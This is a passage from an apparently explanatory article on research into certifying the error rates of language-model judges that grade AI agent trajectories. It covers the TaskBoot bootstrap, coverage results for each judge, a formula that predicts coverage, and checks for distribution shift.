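The 17.5% shows how much the error rate varies from one set of tasks to another, while the certificate's guarantee is about the long-run rate. In simulations where Gan and colleagues knew the true rate, the binomial certificate's guarantee held almost every time, even in three designs meant to break it, because its correction for testing 40 thresholds made it conservative enough to offset the correlation. The study therefore gives good reason to expect some batches with high error rates when attempts are strongly correlated, but it doesn't prove that the binomial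 method generally gives false guarantees.

### Resampling whole tasks

Gan and colleagues replace the binomial calculation with TaskBoot, a bootstrap that treats the task as the unit. For rejections, it works as follows:

1. Take 40 candidate thresholds, spread evenly from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the judge's scores.
2. For each threshold, count how many attempts the judge would reject at each task, n_g, and how many of those were really successes, k_g.
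3. Draw as many tasks as the calibration set contains, with replacement, and calculate the error rate Σk_g/Σn_g over the tasks drawn. Repeat this many times.
4. Certify the threshold if the 99.875th percentile of these error rates is within the budget. This percentile comes from dividing the 5% risk by 40.
5. Choose the certified threshold with the highest coverage, then check it once on tasks that played no part in the choice.

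Suppose the judge rejects ten attempts at each of three tasks, and its only errors are that three of the rejected attempts at the third task were successes. The overall error rate is 3/30, or 10%. If a resample contains the third task twice, the rate is 20%, and if it contains that task three times, 30%. The binomial calculation uses only the total of three errors in 30 cases, while the bootstrap also accounts for their all coming from one task. The requirement in step 4 is strict, because all but about one of the 800 resamples used in the simulations had to stay within the budget.

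In simulations with 20 to 500 tasks and correlations from 0.1 to 0.8, TaskBoot exceeded its budget in at most 1% of trials. Two methods with an exact proof for correlated data were much less useful, because they certified nothing on any of the seven real test sets (7 to 382 tasks). One keeps a single attempt per task, and the other applies a worst-case bound to each task's average error.

TaskBoot has no such proof for small samples. Its accuracy is guaranteed only as the number of tasks grows, and 20 tasks may be too few. *GYROval* (2026) cites an econometrics rule of thumb that calls for about 50 groups when observations within a group are correlated. The two MiniWoB++ test sets had 32 tasks each.

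TaskBoot also calls for caution because it sometimes certified more trajectories than the binomial method. A method that allows for correlation would normally certify fewer than one that ignores it. On the main web test set, TaskBoot certified 58.5% of trajectories for the best-trained judge, compared with 43.0% for the binomial method. The binomial calculation is conservative when it has to cover 40 thresholds, while the bootstrap makes no allowance for errors missing from the sample. If the rejected calibration cases include no successes, every resample has an error rate of zero, however few cases there are. On a code-repair set with seven tasks, TaskBoot certified 13 of 21 trajectories at a 10% error budget. Even if all 13 rejections were correct, the binomial upper limit on the error rate would be 21%. Gan and colleagues don't rely on that result because the set has fewer than 20 tasks.

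The checks on separate tasks are the best evidence that the method works in practice. With an error budget of 10%, the actual rejection error was 2.7% to 3.7% on the main web set and about 1% on tool use.

### How much each judge could decide

The two main test sets are expert-labelled web trajectories from AgentRewardBench (200 attempts at 68 tasks) and tool-use conversations from τ²-bench (1,280 attempts at 84 tasks). The table shows the share of trajectories that each judge could reject on its own at a 10% budget and 95% confidence.

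| Judge | Web: AUROC | Web: certified | Tool use: AUROC | Tool use: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, untrained | 0.897 | 51.0% | 0.798 | 0% |
| 4B model, fine-tuned | 0.925 | 56.0% | 0.899 | 29.3% |
| 4B model, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning | 0.922 | 58.5% | 0.903 | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.929 | 70.4% | 0.794 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.905 | 49.7% | 0.847 | 0% |

Only the small trained judge had a certificate on both the web and tool-use sets. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than it on web tasks, at roughly a hundred times the cost per decision, but ranked tool-use trajectories no better than the untrained 4B model. The trained judge's advantage on tool use came mainly from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added less than half a point. If a review takes six minutes, the trained judge would save about 59 hours of reviewing per thousand web trajectories and 30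 hours per thousand tool-use conversations.

These comparisons have limitations. Only 741 of Claude's 1,280 answers on tool use were in a readable format, and its score excludes the rest. At a budget of 20%, Claude did certify 12.4% of tool use. Coverage also varied between sets of tasks, with the best-trained judge certifying only 15.0% of tool use on the tasks reserved for calibration, about half its figure on the test tasks. All the results come from a single training run, so differences of a few points may not appear in a repeat run.

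The budget limits the share of rejections that are wrong, but some teams care instead about the share of successes that are rejected. On the web set, 52 of 200 attempts (26%) succeeded. The trained judge rejects 117 attempts, so at a 10% error rate it would reject about 12 successes, nearly a quarter of the total. The measured error rate of 2.7% implies only about 3, but the certificate still allows about 12.

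Certified successes were much rarer. At a 10% budget, no judge could release any attempts as successes on any test set. At 20%, only the fine-tuned judge on tool use could do so, releasing 27% of attempts. Automation therefore mostly saves people from reading failures, and a team that wants a clean set of successful attempts still has to check the ones the judge passes.

### Why rescaling the scores cannot help

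Language models are often overconfident, and a common remedy is to rescale their scores so that cases scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. This can't raise certified coverage, because TaskBoot's thresholds are percentiles of the scores and all its counts depend only on the order of the scores. If rescaling turns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.05, 0.3 and 0.99, the order is the same, so the judge rejects the same trajectories and makes the same errors.

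A judge that certifies nothing therefore needs a better ranking, with fewer real successes among its lowest scores. When Claude Sonnet 5 voted ten times on each web trajectory, with the share of votes as its score, its AUROC was 0.686 and it certified nothing. When it instead reasoned once and stated a probability, its AUROC was 0.905. Ten votes allow only eleven different scores, so many trajectories tie. Repeated votes may also add little new evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model carried about as much information as one or two independent ones.

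### When the answer is not in the trajectory

None of the judges Gan and colleagues tried could certify anything on the larger code-repair set, which has 899 attempts at 382 tasks. Hidden tests determine whether a repair succeeded, and their results never appear in the trajectory. The untrained 4B model had an AUROC of 0.531, close to guessing. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.645, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 0.530.

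Judging code repair may not be quite as hopeless as this suggests. Hu and Chong's larger judge caught most of the failed repairs in data drawn partly from the same source of tasks. But their reported accuracy implies that about 30% of its rejections were really successes, so it would need a much stricter threshold to bring that share down to 10%. A judge that could write and run its own tests would have better evidence, but Gan and colleagues tested only judges that read the record.

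### Predicting coverage before training

Gan and colleagues found that two numbers predict how much a judge will be able to certify. One is the agents' success rate, b. The other is the AUROC of the untrained judge, A₀. At a 10% budget, the formula is

certified coverage ≈ 1.08(1 − b)(2A₀ − 1) − 0.05

The first factor is the share of failures, since a judge can reject only what has failed. The second factor is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for one that ranks perfectly. On tool use, where the success rate is 48% and the untrained AUROC is 0.798, the formula predicts 28.5%, and the selected judge certified 29.7%. The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to six of the seven test sets and predicting the remaining one, for each set in turn. The average error was 3.9 percentage points.

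The formula has two fitted numbers but is based on only seven points, two of which come from the sets with 13 and 7 tasks, whose certificates the study describes as unreliable. For terminal sessions, the formula predicted about 47%, while the best judge certified 38%. Still, a team could use it to calculate a rough forecast from a few hundred labelled trajectories before paying for training.

The formula also implies that judges can certify fewer rejections as agents improve, because there are fewer failures to reject. With an AUROC of 0.9, predicted coverage is about 55% for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and 12% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. So far, judges have rarely been able to certify successes instead.

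### Moving to an unfamiliar domain

Gan and colleagues also trained judges without any data from the target domain. A judge trained without web trajectories certified 56.0% of the main web set, almost as much as judges trained on it, but the untrained model already certified 51.0%, so the training added little. A judge trained on everything except τ²-bench certified only 4.5% of the tool-use set, and its AUROC of 0.794 was no better than the untrained model's. They attribute this to the unusual format of the tool-use conversations.

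A certified judge can also produce its own training data. It labels its certified rejections as failures, and the researchers retrain it on those labels. In six rounds on three test sets, at most 4.1% of the labels were wrong. For a judge first trained on other web data, one round raised coverage on the main web set from 57.5% to 58.5%. A second round cut it to 46.5%, although only 2.4% of the new labels were wrong. The certificate limits the number of wrong labels, but the labelled failures can still be a narrow, one-sided set. On tool use, the judge from other domains had no certificate on the calibration tasks, so the procedure correctly stopped before producing any labels.

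Even a judge trained on no data from the new domain needs labels from that domain. The web certificates used 175 labelled trajectories to set the threshold. Training on those labels instead, without self-labelling, gave a coverage of 54.0%, so they were more useful for setting the threshold.

### What happens when the tasks change

A certificate covers new tasks only if they resemble the calibration tasks, and the evidence on moderate changes is mixed. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. But when Kotte moved thresholds between datasets for tasks such as question answering, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. In those 14, the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the target, so it needed to abstain much more often than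 the old threshold required.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of options on ten kinds of changed data. With its certified thresholds, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. With an ordinary confidence score certified the same way, it exceeded the target in 5 to 15. The better score therefore gave some protection, but no guarantee.

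They also monitored how often the model chose each option, looking for sudden changes. This detected 95–99% of cases where the mix of correct answers had shifted. A similar monitor could alert a team when a judge starts rejecting far more or fewer attempts than usual. It would not detect a change in the shop's returns policy that left the rejection rate the same.

To catch that, people have to keep checking some of the trajectories the judge decides alone. If a team draws 29 of the month's rejections at random, each from a different task, and finds that none of them actually succeeded, it can again say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of that month's rejections were wrong.
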